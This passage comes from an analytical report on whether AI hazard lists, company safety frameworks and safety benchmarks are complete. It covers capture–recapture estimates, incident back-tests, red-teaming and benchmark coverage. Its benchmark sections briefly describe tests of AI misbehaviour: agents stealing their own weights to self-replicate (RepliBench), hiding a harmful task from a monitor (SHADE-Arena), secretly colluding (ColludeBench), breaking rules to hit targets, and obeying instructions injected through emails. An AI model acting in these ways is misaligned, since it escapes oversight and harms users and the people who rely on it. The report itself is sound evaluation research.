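But the measures are spread very unevenly across topics. Risk management and testing account for 252 of the 831, about 30%. Only nine, from five documents, concern model alignment, the technical work of making a model follow human intentions. Saeri and colleagues caution that how often a measure appears is not a reliable guide to its importance, and one reliable alignment method would be worth more than a hundred audit procedures. Still, the pool offers developers few ways to prevent misaligned behaviour. The scan also did not assess how well any of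 the measures work or how they affect one another.

### Why many sources can omit the same risk

Nearly all twelve frameworks score zero on open-ended red teaming, which suggests that they do not miss hazards independently. If they did, pooling them would catch almost everything. Twelve frameworks that each had an even chance of missing a particular hazard would all miss it only about once in 4,000 cases ((1/2)¹² = 1/4,096). Dependence between sources also complicates any statistical estimate of how many hazards a set of lists has missed.

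One cause is that the sources borrow from one another and share authors. Siméon Campos, for example, was the lead author of the 2025 framework from which SaferAI took its criteria. That framework is also one of the 13 documents in the mitigation scan, and Campos co-wrote both SaferAI's study and the Oxford comparison. Some overlap is natural because few people have the relevant expertise, but it makes agreement among these sources weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

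Companies can also omit the same risk because they choose risks in similar ways. Maynard, a risk researcher, argues this in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, which compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. (He reworked the paper from a draft he produced with Anthropic's model Fable 5.) Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks companies tend to keep in their own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost.

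The frameworks themselves provide support for some of these filters. On measurability, Cohere explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks and AI that copies itself, saying that research on them lacks mature methods. On severity, OpenAI's 2025 framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which excludes many harms that build up slowly or are hard to count. On auditability, the few companies that invite outsiders to check whether their safeguards still work mostly do so for information security, which already has auditors and established tests.

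OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which is evidence that competition can affect how strictly a company treats a risk on its list. It is harder to tell from published documents whether competition also keeps risks off the list, because no company is likely to give that as its reason.

Shared filters put a limit on pooling. Let F be the set of risks that pass all the filters, and let Lᵢ be the list that company i publishes. If every company applies the same filters, each list lies inside F, and so does their union:

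L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ ⊆ F

Adding more companies to the pool will never add a risk outside F. Real companies don't apply identical filters, so F has no sharp boundary in practice. But a developer that wants to find what its list omits should look for a source whose authors chose their risks for different reasons, even if it already has a dozen company frameworks.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's documents

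Persuasion is an example of a recognised risk that left a company's list and later returned. In December 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, model autonomy, and persuasion, meaning the use of models to convince people to change their beliefs. Each category had its own scale from low to critical.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, explaining that such risks did not fit the criteria of a framework for preventing specified severe harms. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop assessing its models for persuasion before release. It would instead restrict their use in political campaigns and lobbying through its terms of service, and monitor use of the models for violations.

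In May 2026, much of the category returned as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Maynard thinks the change was that regulators had begun to influence the list, and he sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime. He calls risks that drop off a company's list in this way "orphan risks". His term for the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it is the "safety differential".

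OpenAI can reply that it left persuasion out deliberately, under published criteria, and dealt with it by other means. Both OpenAI and Meta say they include a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the decision seemed reasonable, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping with a weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed.

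This reply is a fair defence of leaving persuasion out of one document. To show that its whole safety programme was complete, OpenAI would also have to show that it covered persuasion somewhere else. Its usage policy and monitoring are real controls, but people running a secret influence operation are unlikely to obey the terms of service, so OpenAI has to rely mostly on monitoring to stop them. As Maynard points out, OpenAI published no thresholds for these controls, committed to no responses in advance, and kept no public record of how the controls changed. An outsider therefore couldn't tell how well they worked or whether the company had relaxed them.

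SaferAI found that neither OpenAI nor Meta explains why the risk categories it left out fail its published criteria. A short explanation of which criterion each excluded risk fails, and which policy handles it instead, would take little effort to write. It would also help other developers who borrow the framework see what they need to find elsewhere.

A developer that combined the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks at the end of April 2025 would have found no commitments on persuasion. OpenAI had just removed the category from its framework. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but made no commitments because it considered the capability insufficiently understood. Google DeepMind's framework listed three areas of misuse: CBRN, cyber, and machine-learning research. The later version of Google DeepMind's framework that SaferAI assessed includes harmful manipulation, so a pool assembled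 at that point would have named the risk.

Legal coverage was uncertain too. In the same month, according to Goldman and Kahn, some Members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The final Code does specify harmful manipulation as one of its four systemic risks, and this led OpenAI to put manipulation back in its new framework. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and less developed than its work on other risks, and it has yet to supply evidence that its controls work.

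### Preparing for hazards that nobody has listed

A more radical objection is that adding the missing categories would not address the main problem. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue this in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The essay gives their own views, not those of the institute as a whole. They reviewed five companies' frameworks in versions no later than March 2025.

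They compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who has to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid the ones they can't yet detect. They think the frameworks deal best with known hazards and make almost no provision for undetected ones. They also find OpenAI's 2023 workstream for "unknown unknowns" inadequate, because it promised to identify new categories of risk "as they emerge", and a new hazard could cause a catastrophe before anyone identified it.

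Their most useful argument is that when a model crosses a threshold on the developer's list, it may well have crossed another that nobody thought to include, because a model's abilities tend to improve together. The safeguards that the listed threshold triggers, such as training the model to refuse questions about pathogens, may do nothing about the unlisted ability. Several different abilities may also lead to the same harm. Deep practical knowledge of biology might enable a model to help engineer a pathogen, but so could a great capacity to learn new skills or to plan and delegate. A developer that tests only for biological knowledge could miss the other routes.

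Collman and colleagues also criticise how Anthropic handled persuasion. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it had not left any threat with a substantial amount of risk unevaluated, yet it set persuasion aside as insufficiently understood. They are right that Anthropic had not made its case, because ignorance about a risk is no reason to think that the risk is small. But the omission disproves Anthropic's claim only if very strong persuasion poses a substantial risk, which Collman and colleagues treat as obvious and do not show.

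Collman and colleagues propose estimating the total risk, including the part that comes from hazards nobody has thought of. A developer would publish this figure along with the reliability of its safeguards, the chance that its tests miss something, and the amount of remaining risk it will accept. Any number for unknown hazards would be a guess, and a company under commercial pressure could guess low. Collman and colleagues answer that other people can criticise and improve a published guess, and that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop. That answer has some force, because a developer that publishes an estimate at least has to admit that the figure isn't zero, although the estimate isn't a measurement.

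SaferAI's scores support the factual part of the objection. No company defined acceptable risk in terms of both probability and severity, and none had a serious process for finding new kinds of risk before release. These findings don't depend on the essay's view that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster.

A developer can also prepare for unlisted hazards without estimating them. Some controls limit harm whatever its cause, such as releasing a model to a few users first or keeping the ability to withdraw it quickly. They can reduce the damage from an unlisted hazard, but they don't cover it under the four-part definition, because nobody can test them against a danger nobody has described. These controls get little attention in the pooled documents. Of the 831 measures in the mitigation scan by Saeri and colleagues, only 8 concern staged deployment and 30 concern incident response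 and recovery.

### The risks that government documents mention least

Governments and companies have different reasons for choosing which risks to address, so laws and other government documents might cover risks that companies leave out. To test this, researchers at MIT's AI Governance Mapping project classified more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from an archive called AGORA by how fully each one addresses 24 types of AI risk. They first compared several language models with expert reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the whole archive.

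*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the project's results to examine 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents. It counts how many documents mention each risk and how many describe governance measures for it in detail, usually in at least a paragraph. The table shows the most frequently mentioned risk, a few that company frameworks also address, and those that federal documents address least.

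| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and declining job quality | 36 | 7 |
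| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

For each of the 24 risks, fewer than half of the documents that mention it discuss it in detail. Almost half of all the documents mention the security of AI systems, for example, but only 22% of those documents describe detailed measures.

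Company frameworks and federal government documents fill some of each other's gaps. The government documents give much more attention to influence at scale than to misaligned AI. Most companies were slow to include manipulation, but many have at least a threshold related to loss of control. A developer that read both would have a better list of hazards than one that read only company frameworks.

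Listing a risk may still not help the people most exposed to it. The panel of 272 experts that judged the severity of AI risks also rated how vulnerable different economic sectors are to each one, and considered finance and insurance extremely vulnerable to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. According to Hung and colleagues, only 20% of the federal documents that mention this risk also mention finance and insurance. A developer selling a model to banks could therefore find many documents about AI fraud but few that address banks.

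These figures measure how much attention a risk gets in the documents, not how much protection exists against it. The archive generally excludes laws that are not specific to AI, and environmental, employment and banking laws may already control some of the neglected risks. Proposed documents count as much as enacted ones, even though many proposals never become law. The study provides little information about Europe or individual US states.

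Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, are the clearest candidate for a hazard that both kinds of source neglect. The purchasing and sales agents in the earlier example are one such case. The twelve company frameworks typically concentrate on cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and none of those categories is specifically about dealings between different companies' agents. Only one of 684 federal documents describes any controls for multi-agent risks in detail. Hung and colleagues suggest that lawmakers have avoided the subject because it is new and technical, and because nobody has settled who is accountable when agents cause harm together.

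## How to test whether a hazard list is complete

Hung and colleagues used a list from the MIT AI Risk Repository to find that federal documents neglect multi-agent risks. They could find this gap only because the list has an entry for those risks.

Nobody can prove that a hazard list is complete, because a search that finds nothing missing may have covered the wrong places. AI systems also keep changing, and a new tool or ability can create a hazard that didn't exist when the developer wrote the list. But one missing hazard is enough to show that a list is incomplete, so a developer can test the list by looking for hazards in ways that don't depend on it and counting how many it lacks.

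### What 74 pooled lists contain

The MIT repository is a good list to test because it combines many others. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched research databases, followed citations and asked experts which lists they had missed. They found 74 documents, extracted 1,725 entries and sorted most of these entries into 24 subdomains, such as environmental harm or fraud and scams.

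The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The broadest, a 2024 list by Gipiškis et al., covers 20. It omits AI welfare, unequal performance across groups, the pollution of the information ecosystem and the devaluation of human effort. A developer that relied on any single list would therefore miss at least four subdomains.

The researchers started with an existing set of six risk areas and revised the categories until every relevant risk in the 74 documents had a place. The resulting 24 subdomains therefore fit those documents well, but this is no evidence that they are complete.

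A better test is whether documents added later bring new categories of hazard. Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) describes an early version of the repository with 43 frameworks and 23 risk subdomains. Another 31 documents have since more than doubled the number of entries but added only one subdomain. The new subdomain is probably multi-agent risks, since none of the original 43 documents has an entry there. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the latest nine documents added about 200 entries, and the number of subdomains stayed at 24.

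This levelling off is only mildly encouraging, because the first 43 lists apparently all missed a whole subdomain, and almost any hazard can be filed under a broad category. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compared its 15 categories of risk from workplace AI agents with ten published classifications, including the MIT repository. The ten consistently omitted or only partly covered organisational failures and agents' mistaken actions. Someone could file an agent's mistaken action under the MIT subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" and count it as covered, but a developer reading that heading might never think of an agent that pays the wrong supplier.

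### Estimating what two lists have missed

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many faults a group of inspectors has missed, and *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites a review of ten years' research on that use.

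The same reasoning can apply to hazard lists. Suppose list A has 40 hazards, list B has 30, and 20 appear on both. List A therefore contains two-thirds of the hazards on list B. If the lists are independent, A should also contain about two-thirds of all hazards, which gives a total of 60:

N ≈ (hazards on A × hazards on B) / hazards on both = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the two lists hold 50 different hazards (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are missing from both.

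The estimate fails if one list's authors copied from the other. Suppose the people who wrote list B replaced four hazards they had found themselves with four from list A. Both lists are as long as before, but they now share 24 hazards.

| | Independent lists | Four hazards copied |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on list A | 40 | 40 |
| Hazards on list B | 30 | 30 |
| Hazards on both | 20 | 24 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 50 |
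| Different hazards on the two lists | 50 | 46 |
| Estimated number missing | 10 | 4 |
| Actual number missing, if the total is 60 | 10 | 14 |

The estimated number of missing hazards falls from 10 to 4, even though nobody has found a new one. The actual number rises to 14, because the four hazards dropped from B are no longer on either list. Copying is a realistic worry because AI safety documents borrow so much from one another. Even without copying, the estimate is too low, because famous hazards appear on nearly every list and obscure ones on hardly any.

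Specialised lists can cause the opposite error. One document in the MIT repository covers only environmental harm and another covers only multi-agent risks. They share no subdomains, so the formula divides by zero.

Someone also has to decide which entries match. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Treating these as one hazard increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

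No published study appears to apply capture–recapture to lists of AI risks, but the repository's coverage table allows a rough trial. The broadest list covers 20 subdomains, and the next two cover 18 each. The broadest shares 16 subdomains with each of the other two, which gives an estimate of 22.5 for either pair. The two shorter lists share 13, which gives an estimate of about 25. These estimates are close to the repository's 24, but that is only the number of subdomains the compilers found in published documents, not the true number of kinds of risk. A risk missing from all 74 documents would not change any figure in the trial.

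### Sorting real incidents into the list

An incident back-test checks a hazard list against evidence from outside the safety documents. A reviewer gathers reports of real harm and tries to assign each incident to a hazard on the list. If 6 of 200 incidents match no hazard on it, the list is incomplete, and those six reports show what is missing.

There are plenty of recorded AI incidents to test a hazard list against. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that already displays risks and incidents side by side for each subdomain.

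The person sorting incidents needs to be free to answer "none of these", or every incident will be forced into a category. One way to avoid this is to label the material before looking at the list. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) did this with mentions of AI risk in companies' annual reports. A language model tried to label 100 mentions without seeing the study's ten categories, and succeeded with 96. It produced 107 different labels, which the researchers merged by hand into eight themes. They found no leftover group that suggested a missing category. But four of the ten categories never came up in the sample, so the test couldn't validate those. Annual reports are also a weaker check than incidents, because companies choose which risks to include.

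*Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) checked a list of AI risks to children against reported incidents. Kong first drew up categories from five guides by the American Psychological Association and two child-safety organisations. Kong then searched two incident databases by keyword and found about 250 incidents, 90 of them relevant. Most of the relevant incidents fit categories the guides had already suggested, and the final list has only six: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships. The result supports the guides, although incidents easily fit categories as broad as "mental health". Kong's explanation is that reported incidents tend to be extreme cases, which experts are likely to have thought of already.

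Incidents can also reveal misplaced emphasis. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 incidents with the risks that developers describe in their model documentation and with an earlier version of the MIT repository. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both other sources gave them too little attention. Governance, social effects and threats to human agency, which researchers stressed, accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. Researchers may still be right to stress these risks, because a news report is more likely to describe a faked video than a gradual loss of human agency.

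More seriously, a list built entirely from incidents can omit whole categories of hazard. Two of the repository's 74 documents were built this way, one from 499 incidents involving generative AI and the other from 135 involving chatbots. Neither covers AI that pursues its own goals, dangerous capabilities, multi-agent risks or AI welfare. A developer that relied only on these two would miss the misaligned goals that Anthropic's August Risk Report addresses.

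Back-tests miss any hazard that has not yet caused harm, and many whose harm nobody reported. For a hazard that could kill thousands of people, the first incident would come too late to be a useful test.

### How fast new hazards turn up

A developer can also track how often testing finds a new kind of failure. If the last thousand test sessions didn't find one, the next session probably won't either.

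The Good–Turing estimate is the standard way to estimate the chance that the next failure is of a new kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives it as f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 1,000 sessions each produce one failure, and 20 kinds of failure have appeared only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 20/1,000, or 2%. The formula counts kinds seen once because they suggest that testers have narrowly missed other rare kinds.

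Whether a hazard list looks complete depends on what counts as a separate kind of hazard. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* studied items sampled from language models, not hazards, but found that dividing the items finely made nearly every one new and kept the estimate near 100%. Similarly, the MIT repository's latest update contained about 200 new hazards if each entry counts separately, and none if only subdomains count.

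*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this test for deciding when to stop testing. Developers can choose what counts as a new failure. One sensible option is to count a failure as new if no existing fix would deal with it, which ties the test to the developer's controls.

The method also allows for repeated checking. If a developer recalculates an ordinary estimate after every session and releases the model as soon as the figure looks low enough, it will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability no matter when the developer stops.

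The calculation works like a bet. Suppose a developer wants to show that the next session has less than a 1% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. An imaginary gambler bets that this is true. Each session with nothing new increases the gambler's money by up to 1%, and each new failure costs the gambler up to 99% of it. If the chance were still 1% or more, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum, so reaching it is good evidence that the chance is below 1%. In the simplest version, where the gambler makes the largest allowed bet each time, this takes about 300 sessions in a row with nothing new. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, so that failures found early in testing don't permanently ruin the gambler.

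Li and colleagues also prove that the chance of seeing a new failure approaches zero as testing continues, provided that the pattern of use stays fixed and the system's possible outputs can be counted. This is about as close as testing can come to proving that a hazard list is complete, but rare failures may remain after any finite number of sessions.

The result also measures only how often new failures occur, not how severe they are. Suppose a developer stops testing when the chance of a new kind of failure is below 0.1% per session, and the product then handles a million sessions a day. Up to 1,000 sessions on the first day could show a kind of failure that nobody saw in testing, and one of them might be catastrophic. The method depends on someone recognising each failure, so it would miss harm that no single session reveals, such as users slowly losing a skill. If the developer updates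 the model or gives it new tools, the old bound no longer applies.

A developer could cite a low discovery rate to support the completeness claim in its safety case, if it also stated these conditions.

### Red-teaming without a list

Rare but severe hazards are unlikely to show up in a sample of ordinary use, so someone has to look for them deliberately. One way is open-ended red-teaming, which tests completeness best when the testers haven't seen the developer's list. They record everything that worries them, and someone else checks each finding against the list. Any serious finding with no matching entry shows that the list was incomplete.

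Finding no unlisted hazards is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the testers may have lacked the time, skill or imagination. It can help to use two teams that don't communicate. The developer can then apply capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between the teams' findings to estimate how many hazards both missed. Two separate teams are probably more independent than two published lists whose authors have read each other's work. But if both teams consist of security engineers, they may both overlook how the system could harm a lonely teenager.

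Red-teamers can find hazards that have never caused harm, so their work complements incident reports. They are less likely to find a hazard that takes months to develop or needs several companies' agents to interact, because testers usually have one system and a few weeks. Engineers can search for some of those hazards by analysing how the parts of a system fit together. As SaferAI's low scores for developers showed, few have publicly committed to open-ended red-teaming.

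### Whether longer lists dilute attention

All these tests tend to make lists longer, and a developer might reasonably object to that. A safety team can't investigate 1,725 entries properly, and time spent on minor ones leaves less for biological weapons. The team may protect people better by taking a short list seriously than by skimming a long one.

Listing hazards and ranking them are usually treated as separate steps. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, Neil Thompson, who helped create the MIT AI Risk Repository, describes it as a starting checklist that his team planned to use to find risks that organisations overlook. Slattery and colleagues leave ranking to later work and acknowledge that the repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is.

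The reply is right that nobody can rank a hazard that isn't on the list. But it answers the objection only if someone does the ranking, which takes much more work than collecting entries. Merging duplicates helps, as it did when 107 labels became eight themes. A developer can also review all 24 subdomains briefly, examine in detail only those where its own system seems exposed, and record in writing why it set each of the others aside.

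Those reasons need checking, because a developer may set a hazard aside simply because nobody understands it well yet, as Anthropic did with persuasion.

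## What pooled benchmarks cover

A developer needs evidence that each listed hazard is under control. Much of that evidence comes from benchmarks, partly because they are cheap to run and easy to combine. A developer can download a dozen of them, run its model on every question and report a safety score based on hundreds of thousands of answers. The score's value as evidence depends on which hazards the questions cover and how closely the test conditions resemble real use.

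### Sorting benchmark questions by risk

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked whether well-known benchmarks could supply the evidence that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. They chose five widely used benchmarks from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported in public documents, leaving out tests of coding and mathematics, which reveal little about safety. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether newer questions written by experts would fit the Code better. The six contain 194,955 questions. About 59% come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and about 30% from BBQ, a test of social bias.

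The Code lists features of a model that can contribute to systemic risk. Prandi and colleagues used 13 capabilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to make things up. Human experts labelled each of 597 sampled questions with every capability or propensity it tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then had Gemini label all 194,955 questions.

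The table shows the three most common labels and several rarer ones. The last column gives the share of each benchmark's relevant questions that have a given label, averaged across the six benchmarks so that MMLU doesn't dominate because of its size. The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can have several labels.

| What the question tests | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
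| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

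Two propensities that concern dealings between AI systems, collusion and conflict, also had no questions.

Even the large question counts overstate how well the benchmarks cover a hazard. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer about a fact counts as a hallucination, even if the model simply didn't know. Another 813 questions are classed as tests of misalignment, but most are exam questions about ethical theories, which a model could answer correctly while still ignoring its user's wishes.

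Combining the labels made harmful manipulation look far better covered than it was. Prandi and colleagues grouped the labels under the Code's four systemic risks and found that 88.2% of all the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. The manipulation figure is so high because they included hallucination and bias in that category. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

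### What the six benchmarks can't show

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks can't supply enough evidence on their own to meet the Code, and their figures support this for the six they examined. They also suggest that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous abilities, which doesn't follow. MMLU has no questions about whether a model can copy itself to another computer because it wasn't written to test that, but other tests may well have some. The researchers' survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which were not among the six benchmarks.

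The researchers acknowledge that companies also arrange specialised and often confidential tests with organisations such as METR and Apollo, but object that these tests are not part of any standard system of public accountability. This is a fair complaint about transparency, since outsiders can't assess unpublished results, but a developer may still have tested a hazard thoroughly in private.

The number of questions is also a crude measure of how well a benchmark covers a hazard. Ten long tasks in which a model tries to copy itself could reveal more about that hazard than a thousand multiple-choice questions on how copying works.

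Adding a specialised benchmark to the pool gives a developer a relevant score, but the developer still has to argue from that score to a conclusion about harm. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks were the most common kind of biorisk test in AI companies' reports on their models. But models soon reached the top scores, and it was unclear what those scores implied about the real risk of bioweapons. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* similarly criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for usually not explaining why their results, which often seem strong, indicate safety.

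### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

Newer benchmarks for AI agents fill several of the gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 into ten kinds of risk. Most of the benchmarks test agents that can use tools. Nine of the ten risks are the main target of at least three benchmarks. Multi-agent risks have nine, memory has seven, and privacy and loss of human control have six each.

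Some of these benchmarks directly test abilities for which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. RepliBench has 86 tasks that test whether a model can replicate itself, including whether it can steal a copy of its own weights and set itself up on new computers. In SHADE-Arena, an agent tries to complete a hidden harmful task while appearing harmless to a monitor. For automated AI research, RE-Bench tests agents on research engineering. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) mentions RE-Bench in its survey of agent tests.

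The nine multi-agent benchmarks show how a different kind of source can help, because company frameworks and US federal documents barely cover multi-agent risks. ColludeBench, for instance, tests whether agents secretly cooperate in simulated markets. In its tests, collusion eliminated all the benefit that customers would otherwise have gained from trading. A developer that found this benchmark would have a name and a test for a hazard much like the earlier example of two firms' agents, but would still need a control for it.

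The benchmarks resemble one another in ways that limit what they can show together:

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 40) | What a developer may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in a simplified, isolated setting | 34 | How the agent behaves on real systems |
| Scores the agent by fixed rules | 28 | Whether it caused harm that the rules don't mention |
| Gives the agent a limited set of tools | 26 | What it would do with wider access |
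| Measures safety without usefulness | 24 | Whether it is safe only because it refuses everything |
| Doesn't weight failures by severity | 38 | Whether a failure was trivial or disastrous |

Only one of the 40 benchmarks uses live systems. All nine multi-agent benchmarks use isolated settings and limited tools, so running all nine doesn't show what happens when agents with broad access interact on the open internet.

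A category with many benchmarks can also miss an important hazard. The seven benchmarks on memory mostly concern attackers who plant false information. None of them tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises a long history to save space, although this has happened with real agents. The tenth category, robustness, has no dedicated benchmark, so developers have no standard way to check that an agent that refuses a harmful request will also refuse it when reworded.

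Li and colleagues plausibly argue that simple settings make agents look safer than they are, but comparing OpenAgentSafety with ToolEmu provides only weak evidence for this. OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real software in isolated containers, found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the tasks where it was possible. ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the software, found failures 23.9% of the time. However, the two benchmarks use different tasks, and the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent it tested. Isolating the effect of realism would require running the same agents on the same tasks in both settings.

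### Whether the benchmarks agree

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether all four would rank the models in the same order. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The table gives failure rates for four of the models.

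| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of all the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Kendall's W measures overall agreement among the benchmarks. It is 1 if they all rank the models the same way and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10. Random rankings would agree at least that well about 94% of the time.

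Li and colleagues call these contradictory safety conclusions, which is too strong for most of the comparisons. Three of the four rankings concern different hazards, and a model can be good at refusing to help criminals and bad at spotting a malicious email. This is a reason to use several benchmarks, since each supplies information that the others don't, and to distrust any single figure for how safe a model is.

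AgentDojo and InjecAgent are a fairer test of agreement because both concern prompt injection. Ten of the twelve models had a 0% failure rate on InjecAgent, so it couldn't rank them, but the same ten failed 50% to 100% of the time on AgentDojo. If the developer of one of those ten had used only InjecAgent, it would have reported that its model resisted every attack.

The 100% rates need checking, however. Li and colleagues calculated them by subtracting AgentDojo's security score from one. If a higher score actually means less security, the models that look most vulnerable are really the most resistant. Li and colleagues consider the result genuine and suggest that very capable agents follow every instruction they find, including an attacker's. Under either reading, the two benchmarks would disagree about some models. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's rate would still be 50% on AgentDojo, compared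 with 0% on InjecAgent.

### Known risks, probability and severity

A benchmark made of fixed questions can cover only the hazards its authors thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it.

| Group | What the benchmarks look for | Number |
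|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Familiar failures, using prompts written in advance | 170 |
| Known unknowns | New ways to cause failures that researchers already expect | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems known from other research but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Failures that nobody anticipated | 2 |

The "unknown knowns" include models' tendency to do worse on data unlike their training data. One of the two benchmarks in the last group lets several AI agents interact and tests for unexpected behaviour, such as agents copying one another.

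The last group will probably always be small, because a risk is no longer unknown once someone has written a standard test for it. The review also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out, a problem that would be much easier to fix. If all of them did, a developer could compare the omissions and see whether every benchmark it uses leaves out the same risk.

Yu and colleagues also asked whether the benchmarks measure risk as safety engineers understand it, which takes both the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences. Most measure neither. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the proportion of tests that a model passes or fails. Papers sometimes present this as the probability of unsafe behaviour, but it depends on which prompts the authors chose. The review suggests adjusting it for how often people make each kind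 of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common the request is

Suppose a model answers 5% of a benchmark's requests for hateful content and 20% of its requests for help with sabotaging a power grid. These results make sabotage look like the bigger problem. But if 1 in 1,000 real requests is for hateful content and 1 in a million is for help with sabotage, the model will produce 250 hateful answers and one answer about sabotage per five million requests.

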